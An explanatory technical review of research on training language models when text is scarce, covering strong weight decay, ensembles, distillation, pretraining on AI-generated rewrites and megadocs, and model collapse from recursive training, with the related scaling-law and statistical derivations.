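Overfitting limits what standard training can do with extra compute, but the standard settings date from when text was plentiful. Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with a fixed dataset and unlimited compute. Using 200 million tokens of web text, they first tried the usual approach of adding epochs and parameters, but it soon failed. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

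The first remedy was stronger regularisation, a general name for methods that discourage a model from memorising its training data. Weight decay is one of these. It keeps pulling every parameter towards zero, so that only patterns that help repeatedly survive. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss fell steadily as models grew:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

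N is in billions of parameters. An infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43, against 3.75 for the best standard model.

The second remedy was an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions the developer averages. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each outperformed the projected limit for a single model of any size. This is probably because a single model tends to learn one of several useful patterns in the data, and models with different random starting points learn different ones.

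Kim and colleagues expressed the gains as a data saving, which is how many times as much text the standard method would need to match the result.

| Method | Lowest loss | Data saving with unlimited compute (extrapolated) | Data saving in models they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.75 | 1× | 1× |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29× | 2.09× (one model, 1.4 billion parameters) |
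| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17× | 3.75× (five models, 1.4 billion parameters each) |

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members, but distillation removes most of this extra compute. Kim and colleagues had eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a single model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original. This model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. A fresh copy of a single model, trained on text which that model generated, also outperformed it as long as the original text was mixed in.

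Saving data this way takes far more compute. If each of the five large models trained for 16 epochs, the method's usual setting at that size, the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. A compute-optimal single pass over 200 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, roughly ten thousand times less. At fourfold growth a year, compute takes between six and seven years to increase that much. The table understates the savings from this extra compute, because the standard models in the comparison already used repeated text and were far larger than compute-optimal. Even allowing for that, the method uses a lot of compute for the data it saves.

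Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens. Their fitted curves suggest that the data savings would stay about the same for larger datasets, but 1.6 billion tokens is still far fewer than 30 trillion.

They report a larger saving in data, 17.5×, for further training of an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion. However, part of this gain came from better settings. With 4 billion tokens, smaller batches alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the model trained on 73 billion tokens did not get the same improvement.

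Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a smaller gain from adding masking to strong weight decay. They hid random words in the input and trained the model to predict the next word from both the complete and the masked text, which makes it harder to rely on memorised details. They estimate that this helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. The reduction in loss grew with model size, from 0.006 at 72 million parameters to about 0.03 at 1.4 billion. The largest model also gained ten percentage points on a set of yes-or-no questions, but this is weak evidence of improvement because the model trained without masking scored 45%, worse than guessing.

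Xu and colleagues also tested other researchers' finding that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, learn more from limited text than standard models. With ordinary weight decay, they reproduced the result, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the standard one. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the standard model's was 3.42, so most of the apparent advantage had come from poor settings in the standard model.

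### What an infinitely large model would save

The scaling law limits how much text a developer can save by building a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the law's exponents as α = 0.34 for model size and β = 0.28 for data.

Take a compute-optimal model. For the same compute, making it 1% larger leaves room for about 1% less text. This lowers the loss due to limited size (the size penalty) by 0.34% of its value and raises the loss due to limited text (the data penalty) by 0.28% of its value. At the optimum these two changes cancel out, so

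0.34 × size penalty = 0.28 × data penalty

and the size penalty is about 0.82 times the data penalty. Now let the model become infinitely large. The size penalty disappears, and the data penalty can rise to 1.82 times its old value before the total loss returns to where it was. The data penalty is proportional to 1/D^0.28, so the developer can cut the text by a factor of

1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

An infinitely large model would still need about one eighth of the text the original model used, or about 3.5 trillion tokens if the original used 30 trillion.

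The result does not depend much on the constants. Those of Qin and colleagues are quite different but also give 8.5×, and combining the ends of their 95% intervals in every way gives savings of about 6× to 13×. Villalobos and colleagues describe the same limit by fixing the amount of text. They calculate that with 300 trillion tokens, ever larger models could improve only as much as ordinary scaling would with up to a hundred times more compute.

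The starting point matters more, because an overtrained model is small for the amount of text it has seen and so has more to gain from added size. At ten times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, the same calculation gives a saving of about 34×, and at a hundred times it gives about 200×. Developers who have been overtraining could therefore save a lot of text by building larger models, but they would lose the low running costs that made overtraining attractive.

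There is also reason to doubt the formula itself when text is scarce. It adds the two penalties separately, which implies that a given increase in text lowers the loss equally for small and large models. Xu and colleagues found that large models benefited more. They propose combining the penalties instead:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ controls how sharply training changes from being limited by model size to being limited by text. When both formulas were fitted to runs with up to 300 million unique tokens and used to predict runs with 400 million, the typical error was 0.006 for the new formula and 0.031 for the old one. Under the new formula, even an infinitely large model has a data penalty, so the possible saving is still finite, but there is no reason to expect it to be exactly 8.5×.

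### The gap between models and people

Savings of this size look small compared with the difference in how much data models and people learn from. Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, puts that difference at close to a million-fold, based on his estimate that a person takes in 200 million tokens. For a training set of 30 trillion tokens, the ratio is 150,000. Even a 200-fold saving would leave 150 billion tokens, 750 times what a person takes in. The data savings from ensembles can't be multiplied by that 200-fold saving, because they already assume very large models.

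Patel rejects the suggestion that the human brain learns quickly because it is so large. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, while he puts leading models at about 5 trillion parameters. But he argues that larger models can save far too little data for size to be the explanation, and that people must be on a different scaling curve. His conclusion is reasonable for models trained in the present way but weaker for neural networks in general. The formula describes only one method of training, and the results with weight decay show that developers had not tuned even that method for scarce data.

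Another reply is that the comparison measures the wrong kind of learning. An adult who learns a programming language in a few weeks draws on decades of experience, whereas a model starts pre-training knowing nothing. It would be fairer to compare the adult with a trained model learning from its prompt. Models can often use an unfamiliar software tool after reading its documentation once, or follow a new notation after seeing one example. On this view, pre-training is slow but only has to happen once.

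Patel answers that new skills are still hard to teach after pre-training, because developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single skill and the model then needs a great deal of practice. His evidence is mostly what companies buy, which does not show how little data would have been enough. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests the amount can be smaller than developers assume. When researchers taught trained models to write out long chains of reasoning, many passes over a small set of examples could work better than one pass over a much larger set. In one comparison, repeated training on 200 examples also caused less forgetting of earlier knowledge. But these models may already have had most of the ability they needed, and the examples may mainly have shown them how to use it.

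Learning from a prompt does not change the model's parameters, so what the model learns is lost when the prompt is gone, and a prompt can hold only so much. A person who spends ten years on a research problem keeps building on what they learned from earlier attempts. Current models can keep notes, but notes are a poor substitute for the judgement a researcher develops over those years.

Others say the count should include evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. Patel objects that the human genome is too small to store a trained brain. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, of which only 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. The genome is closer to 750 megabytes, at two bits for each of its 3 billion base pairs, and the smaller size strengthens his point. He thinks evolution more likely supplied good learning rules and goals,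 while the detailed knowledge still comes from experience.

A small genome could still give people useful expectations about the world. In 2018 Dubey and colleagues tested how much people depend on such expectations by changing a simple video game. For instance, they drew objects as plain blocks and disguised which surfaces a player could stand on. When they hid the main visual cues, people took more than twenty minutes to finish the game, up from under two. This shows that much of people's speed at new tasks comes from what they already expect, but not which of those expectations they inherited and which they learned as children.

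The human total also leaves out sensory experience, which Patel estimates would raise it to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Another estimate, based on how much information cells in the retina transmit, is that a child receives about 300 terabytes of visual input by the age of 12, compared with roughly 80 terabytes for a model trained on 40 trillion tokens of text.

But people born blind miss nearly all of this input and are just as intelligent as everyone else. Deaf people who sign and read take in fewer words than the 200 million in Patel's estimate, and they too have the same general intelligence as other people. The volume of sensory data therefore cannot explain much of the gap. Some physical experience may still be essential, since blind and deaf people can touch and move things, and a model trained only on text cannot.

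The million-fold figure is best read as a comparison of whole training histories. It is a poor guide to how much data a trained model needs to learn its next skill, which matters more for superhuman research because a system would have to learn from a handful of new results that no earlier text describes. Nobody seems to have measured that amount well. Counting evolution as training is also not a full defense of current methods, because if evolution produced learning rules that let a brain manage with so little data, then such rules exist, and developers might find something similar.

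### If a learning method closed the gap

A system that learned as efficiently as people would have plenty of human text. Thirty trillion tokens equals 150,000 lifetimes of listening and reading, and even the 73-billion-token mathematics collection equals 365. Specialised fields with small literatures would no longer be at a disadvantage. The benefit could be even larger above human level, where useful data would come from the system's own experiments, because the system would need far fewer of them to learn the same lesson. It would still need some experiments, since no learner can get from human text a discovery that the text does not contain or imply.

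How much compute the method needs depends on how it works. One pass over 200 million tokens with a 5-trillion-parameter model takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of 10^26. If that were enough, many more organisations could afford to train leading models. But a method that needed ten thousand times as much computation per token would take 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and compute would matter as much as it does now.

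Most known ways of saving data use more compute on each piece of data. Ensembles and masked inputs do this with text. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 game-playing system, does it by learning to predict what will happen in a game and using those predictions to plan ahead. After the equivalent of two hours' play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human benchmark on 15 of them, though it did very badly on some that require long exploration. Byrnes expects there to be methods that save data with less compute. He has guessed that human-level AI could eventually be trained from scratch on a single gaming graphics card, mainly because of his views on how much computation the brain performs.

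Developers can profit from their models without closing the gap. Patel notes that they can spread the cost of inefficient training over billions of uses, whereas a person who had to read every public program before writing one would never be worth training. This works much better for common tasks, where one large dataset serves many customers, than for an unsolved research problem, which may have few relevant examples and offer little chance to reuse the training. For such problems, Patel says, the labs are counting on automated researchers to find a more efficient way to learn.

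## Experiments on pre-training with AI-generated text

Ensembles and strong weight decay help a model learn more from the text a developer already has. A developer can also use surplus compute to have a language model write new text based on the old. Since 2025, several groups have trained models from scratch on mixtures of human and generated text to measure how much the generated text helps. For systems beyond human level, it matters whether the gain depends on a stronger model writing the text.

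### How a model rewrites a corpus

The developer instructs a language model, the generator, to rewrite each web page, for example as a clear encyclopaedia article with the same content. A simple filter removes outputs that are far too short or too long. The developer then shuffles the new documents together with human-written ones in a chosen ratio and trains another model, the learner, on the mixture.

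Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, describe an advertisement for a Porsche cooling part. Their generator, a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Mistral, rewrote it as tidy paragraphs and, in a second version, as questions and answers. Some of the answers were nonsense. The advertisement used "bolts" as a verb for how the part attaches, but the generator produced a question about where to install the bolts.

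Textbook-style generation keeps much less of the original. The generator uses a web page only to draft an outline for a ten-chapter book, then writes each chapter from the outline alone. One page led to a textbook on the Baltimore Orioles baseball team's spring training. Most of the detail in such a book has to come from the generator's training data or be made up.

Generated text could help pre-training in four ways. Cleaner wording means the model uses less computation on website menus and broken sentences. Stating a fact in several ways can make it easier to recall, because a language model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer that B is A. New text can also make explicit the links between documents that ordinary pre-training processes separately, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. The generator may also add knowledge that the source text lacked, which is distillation.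 A laboratory training the world's best model has no stronger model to generate its text, so it can count only on the first three.

### Rewrites and textbooks against web text

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The human-written text was unfiltered Common Crawl. They scored each model by its average loss on 14 other kinds of English text, such as books, patents and court opinions, and on Wikipedia articles.

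| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewrites only | About the same at 1 billion parameters; projected to be worse for larger models |
| One third rewrites | Same loss after 5 to 10 times less training, at larger data budgets |
| Two thirds rewrites | Similar to one third, but slightly worse for larger models |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| One third textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
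| Two thirds textbooks | Worse |

In a finer search with about 400 more models, the best share of encyclopaedia-style rewrites was around 30%. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% towards 30% as models and datasets grew. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. The search included shares of 20% and 50% but none in between, so the 30% figure is approximate.

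Larger generators did not always produce better training text. Kang and colleagues compared Llama 3 generators of three sizes by training a 1-billion-parameter learner on 5 billion tokens, of which at most 20% were rewrites. The 8-billion-parameter generator produced better text than the 3-billion one. The 70-billion generator's questions and answers were no better than the 8-billion one's, and its encyclopaedia-style articles were worse. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, also found that a generator's quality did not predict the quality of its rewrites. If rewriting worked mainly by passing on the generator's knowledge, the largest generator should have had an advantage.

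The 5- to 10-fold speed-up leaves out the compute used to write the text. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, include it:

C = 6ND + 4N_r × R × D

N is the size of the learner, N_r is the size of the generator, D is the number of training tokens and R is the share of them that are rewrites. The factor of 4 covers reading the original page and writing the new one. For a 1-billion-parameter learner and a 7-billion-parameter generator, each rewritten token takes 28 billion operations to produce and 6 billion to train on. If one third of the tokens are rewrites, the average compute per training token rises about 2.6 times, which reduces the speed-up to between two and four times. The extra compute matters much less if the learner is larger than the generator or if many models share the same rewrites.

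### Larger learners

Roberts and colleagues tested whether rewriting still helps at larger scale. Their human text was a collection of educational web pages. The rewrites came from FinePhrase, a collection of 486 billion tokens generated by SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. It contains pages rewritten as mathematical explanations, FAQs, tables or tutorials. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) introduced FinePhrase after comparing different instructions, generators and source texts.

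They added two terms to the usual scaling law:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F

F is a penalty for repeating human text, and is zero when human text is plentiful. E(R) is the loss that a model of unlimited size would still have after training on unlimited text, with a share R of rewrites. Such a model would reproduce its training mixture exactly, so its remaining loss depends on how closely that mixture resembles the test text. Rewrites lower E(R) if they cover something in the test text that the human pages lack, and raise it if they displace human text that was a better match. This is why the best share of rewrites is usually between 0% and 100%.

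Roberts and colleagues fitted this law to small runs and predicted that, at 10^22 FLOP, a 32% share would be best for predicting a broad range of text. They then trained 22-billion-parameter models with shares of 0%, 32%, 50% and 100%. The 32% model did best, and its loss was within 1.1% of the prediction. At 3 × 10^18 FLOP, the best share was under 10%, partly because generating text takes up more of a small compute budget.

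The 32% model also predicted 10 of the 16 kinds of test text better than SmolLM2 itself, using about a tenth of SmolLM2's training compute. A generator's ability therefore doesn't strictly limit what a learner can gain from its text. But the model trained only on human text already beat SmolLM2 on six of the 16, so the rewrites account for only four of the 10.

Much of the remaining gain looks like distillation. About a third of the average improvement came from a single test on programming languages, and SmolLM2 had trained on large collections of code, which the educational web pages mostly lacked. For mathematics and code, the best share of rewrites rose to 100%, which makes sense if the gain came from SmolLM2's knowledge of those subjects. With a different collection of human text, rewriting still helped, but by less.

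Commercial developers already use rewriting in much larger training sets. DatologyAI, which sells data preparation services, used its BeyondWeb rewriting method as one step in preparing 7 trillion tokens for AFM-4.5B, a 2025 model from Arcee AI. The total includes human text, and other steps also improved the data, so the model's performance is weak evidence of how much the rewrites contributed.

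### Many versions of the same page

When human text is scarce, a developer can have the generator rewrite each page many times. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) gave a 300-million-parameter learner 164,000 web documents, or about 200 million tokens. Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote each document up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. They trained the learner on the human and generated text for as many epochs as helped, with strong weight decay to limit overfitting.

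The loss on new pages from the same web collection fell from 3.55 with human text alone to 3.41 with 32 rewrites per document, and was levelling off by then. To express this as a data saving, Kim and colleagues used a curve from their 2025 study, which relates loss to the amount of human text under standard training:

L = 1.30/D^0.23 + 1.89

D is in billions of tokens. A loss of 3.55 corresponds to about 0.35 billion tokens and a loss of 3.41 to about 0.51 billion. The ratio of these token counts, 1.48× before rounding, is the data efficiency. Rewriting helped about as much as another 100 million tokens of human text, but the generator had to write about 3.7 billion tokens.

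Ordinary training shuffles the rewrites among unrelated pages. Kim and colleagues instead joined all the versions of a page into one long "megadoc", with the human original at the end, which raised data efficiency to 1.64×. They suspect the order matters because predicting a detailed original from simplified versions teaches the model more than the reverse.

A second kind of megadoc did better still. The generator split each page into pieces and inserted explanations of the reasoning or background knowledge that connects each piece to the next. With 32 explanations per page, this method reached 1.80× and raised average accuracy on three sets of science and common-sense questions by 9%, compared with 5% for simple rewriting. The advantage of megadocs over simple rewriting grew with the number of generated passages, mostly because the learner could train for about five times as many steps before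 overfitting.

These savings are modest compared with the gap between models and people, and some may come from distillation. Llama 3.1 8B had learned from far more than 200 million tokens, and the prompt for the inserted explanations explicitly called for missing background knowledge. But Kim and colleagues found that a learner five times larger gained more from the same generated text. If the text had helped only by closing the gap between a weak learner and a strong generator, the larger learner should have gained less.

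### Gains without a stronger generator

An experiment can rule out distillation from a stronger model if the generator is no larger than the learner and has trained on the same text. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came close to meeting these conditions in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of human text, repeated 20 times. They then found pairs of related documents in that text and trained the model further to write the second document of each pair when given the first. The model generated 75 billion tokens of new documents. Finally, they trained a fresh 3-billion-parameter model on both the human and the generated text, for 200 billion tokens in total.

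The new documents were not paraphrases. From a page reviewing coffee houses in San Diego, for example, the generator wrote an essay on espresso machines and coffee beans. Yang and colleagues describe what it learned with this formula:

P(d₂ | d₁) = ∫ P(d₂ | c) P(c | d₁) dc

Here d₁ is the original document, d₂ is the new one and c is an underlying concept, such as coffee in San Diego. To predict d₂ well, the model must infer which concept d₁ is about and then what else people write about it. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that related documents have nothing in common beyond the concept.

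The model trained only on repeated human text averaged 47.7% accuracy on six sets of questions, and the one that also used generated text averaged 50.0%. A model trained on twenty times as much distinct human text, 200 billion tokens, scored 53.2%, so the generated text provided about 42% of the gain from the extra human text. Doubling the model's size instead, which roughly doubles the training compute, gave a similar gain of 2.7 points.

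With 50 billion human tokens and a trillion training tokens, generated text provided 48% of the accuracy gain that came from having nearly ten times as much human text. But both gains were under two points, and on one measure of web text prediction, generated text provided only a sixth of the benefit of the extra human text.

The improvement came even though 15.1% of the generated documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger one contained a checkable factual error, compared with 1.8% of the human documents. The generator had no outside source of facts, though a small outside model helped match the related documents. Yang and colleagues did not count the compute used for generation when they matched the training runs, so their method used more compute than repeating the text.

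Roberts and colleagues ran a similar test with rewriting. For each learner, they trained a generator of the same size on the same 5 billion tokens, using less compute than the learner would get. To teach the generator to follow instructions, they also trained it on 7 million tokens of rewrites by a stronger model, which could have brought in only a little outside knowledge. At all four model sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, adding the generator's rewrites to the learner's training data gave a lower loss on general text than the best run on human text alone.

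Rewrites helped more as compute increased relative to the amount of human text. For the 3-billion-parameter learner, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% when compute allowed three passes over the human text to 71% when it allowed 24. Rewrites improved question answering only in longer runs, and the smallest model nearly always answered questions best without them. The models trained on human text alone began to overfit after three passes. Stronger regularisation might have delayed this and reduced the advantage of rewriting.

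Kim and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B learned from its own rewrites of a set of articles totalling only 1.3 million tokens. The model then had to answer questions about the articles. Training on the articles repeatedly improved its accuracy by up to 3.5%, while training on 840 million tokens of its rewrites improved it by 16.6%. This is the most relevant result for automated research, where a system would have to learn from a few new findings, but the method used about 650 generated tokens for each original token.

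However, training on more AI-generated text does not always help. In 2025, Kim and colleagues improved a single model with text that an earlier copy of it had written without a source document. They have since found that a large ensemble of models trained on such text does no better than an ensemble trained normally, but that rewrites and megadocs lowered the projected limit of the ensemble's loss by at least 0.12. The text written without a source seems to have given a single model the benefit of an ensemble, while the rewrites added a further benefit.

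### What generated text can and cannot add

It may seem odd that a model can improve by training on text that it, or an equally knowledgeable model, wrote. A result from information theory called the data processing inequality sets a limit on this. Let W be the facts about the world, X the human text, G the generator and Y the generated text. The generator produces Y using only X, its own parameters and random choices, so

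I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X, G)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The formula means that generated text cannot contain more information about the world than the human text and the generator contain together. If the generator learned only from X, the limit is the information in X alone. For example, if the documents neither state nor imply who paid for a bridge, no number of rewrites can reveal it, and any name that appears in one is a guess.

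The inequality does not account for the work needed to extract information. The product of two large primes determines both primes, so writing them down adds no information in this sense, yet finding them could take an enormous amount of computation. Similarly, a set of axioms already implies all its theorems. A generator that works out such a consequence and writes it down saves the learner that work, and the consequence may even be new to every human expert.

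Language models also miss many simpler implications. Yang and colleagues argue that their method works only because Transformers are poor at connecting related documents on their own. On this view, rewriting uses compute to make up for inefficient learning, so a learner as efficient as a person would gain less from it.

The limit is less restrictive in AI research than in medicine, because the code, data and random settings of a training run determine its result, and a system with enough compute can do the run to find out. A generator that only writes about the run has to guess the result unless it can predict it from what it knows. Generated text about new ideas therefore needs experiments or another verifier to separate correct conclusions from plausible mistakes.

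### Learning beyond what experts know

None of these experiments involved knowledge beyond the human record, and people could already answer the questions. The largest training run used about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of 10^26.

Loss on human text is also a poor way to detect training data of superhuman quality. By the reasoning behind E(R), a model has the lowest loss when its training mixture resembles the test text. If a generator wrote better explanations than any person, training on them could raise the loss because people do not write that way. Researchers would instead need to test whether the trained model could do something new.

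The results on generator size are similarly hard to extrapolate. Rewriting a web page may be so easy that a smarter model would not do it much better than an 8-billion-parameter one. Writing a textbook on a subject that no person understands would depend far more on the generator's ability. The poor results for textbooks came from a 7-billion-parameter model released in 2023, so they are weak evidence about what today's best models could write.

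Generated text may also contain more errors when it goes beyond what humans already know. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the generator made fewer factual errors when it had trained on more text, but a new research field would have little text to train on. Yang and colleagues could measure the error rate because the correct facts were already known. Nobody has yet measured how many errors a learner can tolerate when the generated text describes discoveries that no human expert can check.

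## Model collapse and the loss of information in repeated training

Most experiments with AI-generated text cover a single round, in which one model writes text and another trains on it. A laboratory that relied on such text to get beyond human level would have to repeat the process, with each new model learning partly from the output of earlier ones. Model collapse is the loss of information that can build up over these rounds. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), the *Nature* paper that made the idea widely known, distinguishes two stages. In early collapse, a model loses rare cases, or the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less.

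### The simplest case

The effect appears even when the model is just a bell curve (a Gaussian), described by its mean and its variance, which measures how spread out the values are. Someone fits a curve to n numbers, draws n new numbers from it, fits another curve to those, and so on, without reusing the original numbers.

Let μ be the mean of the current curve and v its variance. The next fit uses the average of the new sample, m, and the average squared distance from m:

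v_new = (1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − m)²

The sample average is the point from which the squared distances are smallest, so the numbers look slightly less spread out around m than they are around μ. The difference is exactly the squared error in the average:

(1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − m)² = (1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − (m − μ)²

The first term on the right has an expected value of v, and the second has an expected value of v/n. Therefore

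E[v_new] = (1 − 1/n) × v

After t generations of n numbers each, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)^t times the original. With n = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations. With n = 1,000,000, the same number of generations would remove only about 0.01%.

Statisticians can correct the shrinkage by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. This happens because random errors multiply from one generation to the next, and a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting amount. With n = 100, a typical run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations with the corrected formula and about 13% with the uncorrected one. The averages are higher because the variance grows a lot in a few runs.

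Sampling is only one source of error. A model may also be too simple to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The training procedure may also fail to find the best fit. Either error can add to the sampling error or partly cancel it.

### Why rare cases disappear first

A loss of variance affects rare values much more than common ones. If the variance of a normal distribution falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, the share of values within one original standard deviation of the mean rises from 68% to about 90%, while values more than three original standard deviations away become more than 3,000 times rarer.

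The same thing happens with individual facts. Suppose a fact appears in one of every M documents and a model generates M documents. Even if the model reproduces every frequency perfectly, the chance that the fact appears in none of them is (1 − 1/M)^M, or about 37%. For a fact ten times as common, the chance is about 0.005%. If the next model trains only on those documents, it cannot recover a fact missing from them.

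*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) calculates how long an item survives in this idealised setting. If it appears λ times in the original data, the probability that it is still present after k generations is at least

1 − e^(−λ/k)

An item that appeared 100 times has a better than 99.99% chance of surviving ten generations, while the formula's lower bound for an item that appeared once is only about 10%. This matters for research because a new discovery is at first described in only a few documents.

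Developers also remove rare cases on purpose. They often have a language model ignore improbable tokens when it generates text, or lower its "temperature", which makes likely tokens even more likely. This reduces nonsense, but it also makes the text less varied than the model's training data.

### The language-model experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters that Meta had pre-trained. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the 64 tokens that follow each block. They trained the next model on these continuations and repeated the process to a ninth generation.

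Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. When later generations were trained only on generated text, perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28. It had been 115 before the model was trained on any of the articles, so the later models kept most of the benefit of training. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original articles, performance deteriorated only slightly.

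Individual outputs could be much worse than these averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, a ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Discouraging repeated phrases did not help, and perplexity doubled.

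The experiment replaced far more human data than a laboratory would. At each generation, the experimenters discarded either all or 90% of the original articles as training targets, although they still took the prompts from those articles. They generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so the text was less varied than it had to be, and they did not select the better outputs. The result shows that careless replacement does damage, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a developer keeps the original text.

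### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the effects of replacing data and accumulating it. They pre-trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, which contains 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. The next model trained only on that new collection in one series, and on the original stories plus everything generated since in the other.

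Replacing the earlier data with model-generated data at each generation raised the loss in every setup tested, and one eighth-generation model wrote words such as "possibilitant". When the generated data was added to the earlier data instead, the loss stayed the same or fell. The larger training sets explain only part of this difference, since models trained on equally large sets of purely generated data still deteriorated, though more slowly.

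The mathematics is easiest to follow in linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. Each generation's model labels a batch of examples, with some random noise, and the next model learns from those labels. If each batch replaces the last, all the noise from earlier rounds carries over and the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, n. If the batches accumulate, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. Its noise therefore shifts the fit by 1/i as much, and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total is

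1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first model's error. However large n becomes, this sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Data for each new model | Error relative to the first model | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Latest batch only, fixed size | n | 100 |
| Latest model's output only, in growing amounts | About 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | About 5.2 |
| Original data and all generated batches | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | 1.63 |

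The result holds even though the human share of the data falls to 1% by the hundredth generation and keeps shrinking towards zero. It depends on the original data staying in the training set and on no later batch being large compared with everything before it.

However, a bounded error is a weak guarantee. By the hundredth generation, the training set is 100 times its original size. If people had labelled all of it, the error would have fallen to a hundredth of its original value. With generated labels, it rises by 63%, because those labels add noise but no new information about the world. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulation leaves the final model worse than one trained on the real data alone.

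Accumulation worked less well for small image generators trained on photographs of faces, where it slowed the deterioration but didn't stop it. The images still varied in major features such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to produce glasses or accessories, as one would expect if rare details disappear first.

Keeping the old data and training each model from scratch are both much closer to what laboratories do. But TinyStories is an easy test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so even the "human" data in this experiment came from AI, and kindergarten-level stories contain little rare knowledge to lose.

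### When more data stops helping

A second line of work examines whether models still improve as their training sets grow. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) study an idealised learner that can answer a question only if the answer appeared in its training data. Some questions are much more common than others: the frequency of the i-th most common question is proportional to 1/i^β, where β is greater than 1. Word frequencies in human language follow a similar pattern.

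Trained on T human examples, the learner has an error that falls roughly as T^(−c), where c = 1 − 1/β. Now suppose that the examples come from a generator that itself learned from T₀ human examples. The generator has seen only about the T₀^(1/β) most common questions, so the learner's error becomes

error ≈ T^(−c) + T₀^(−c)

The second term does not depend on T. With β = 3/2, a generator trained on a million examples can answer about 10,000 questions. The questions it can't answer leave an error of about 1%, ignoring constant factors, however much text it generates. In a chain of n generations of models, each trained only on the previous one's output, the second term is n times as large.

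Adding human data eventually gets the learner past this point. If a share π of the examples is human, the error levels off and then starts to fall again once the total number of examples reaches roughly T₀/π. In the example above, with 1% human data, that takes about 100 million examples, of which a million are human. The human portion therefore has to be as large as the generator's own training set before the error falls again. In *Data Value in the Age of Scaling*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025) derived the same three phases of fast learning, stagnation and renewed learning under looser assumptions, and observed them in an image-classification task.

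Dohmatob and colleagues used one model's answers to train a small Transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The Transformer eventually stopped learning new divisors, while a model trained on real examples went on to learn rarer ones.

In this theory the generated examples are correct but incomplete. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, look at examples that are systematically wrong. They again use linear regression, on a mixture of real and generated examples. When there are many more examples than parameters, the error is approximately

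error ≈ σ² × d/n + p² × c²

Here d is the number of parameters, n is the total number of examples, σ² is the noise in the labels and p is the generated share. The quality gap c² measures how far the generator's answers are from the truth. The regression averages the two sources in proportion to their shares, so its error is p times the generator's, and its squared error is p²c². Collecting more data in the same proportions shrinks the first term but not the second.

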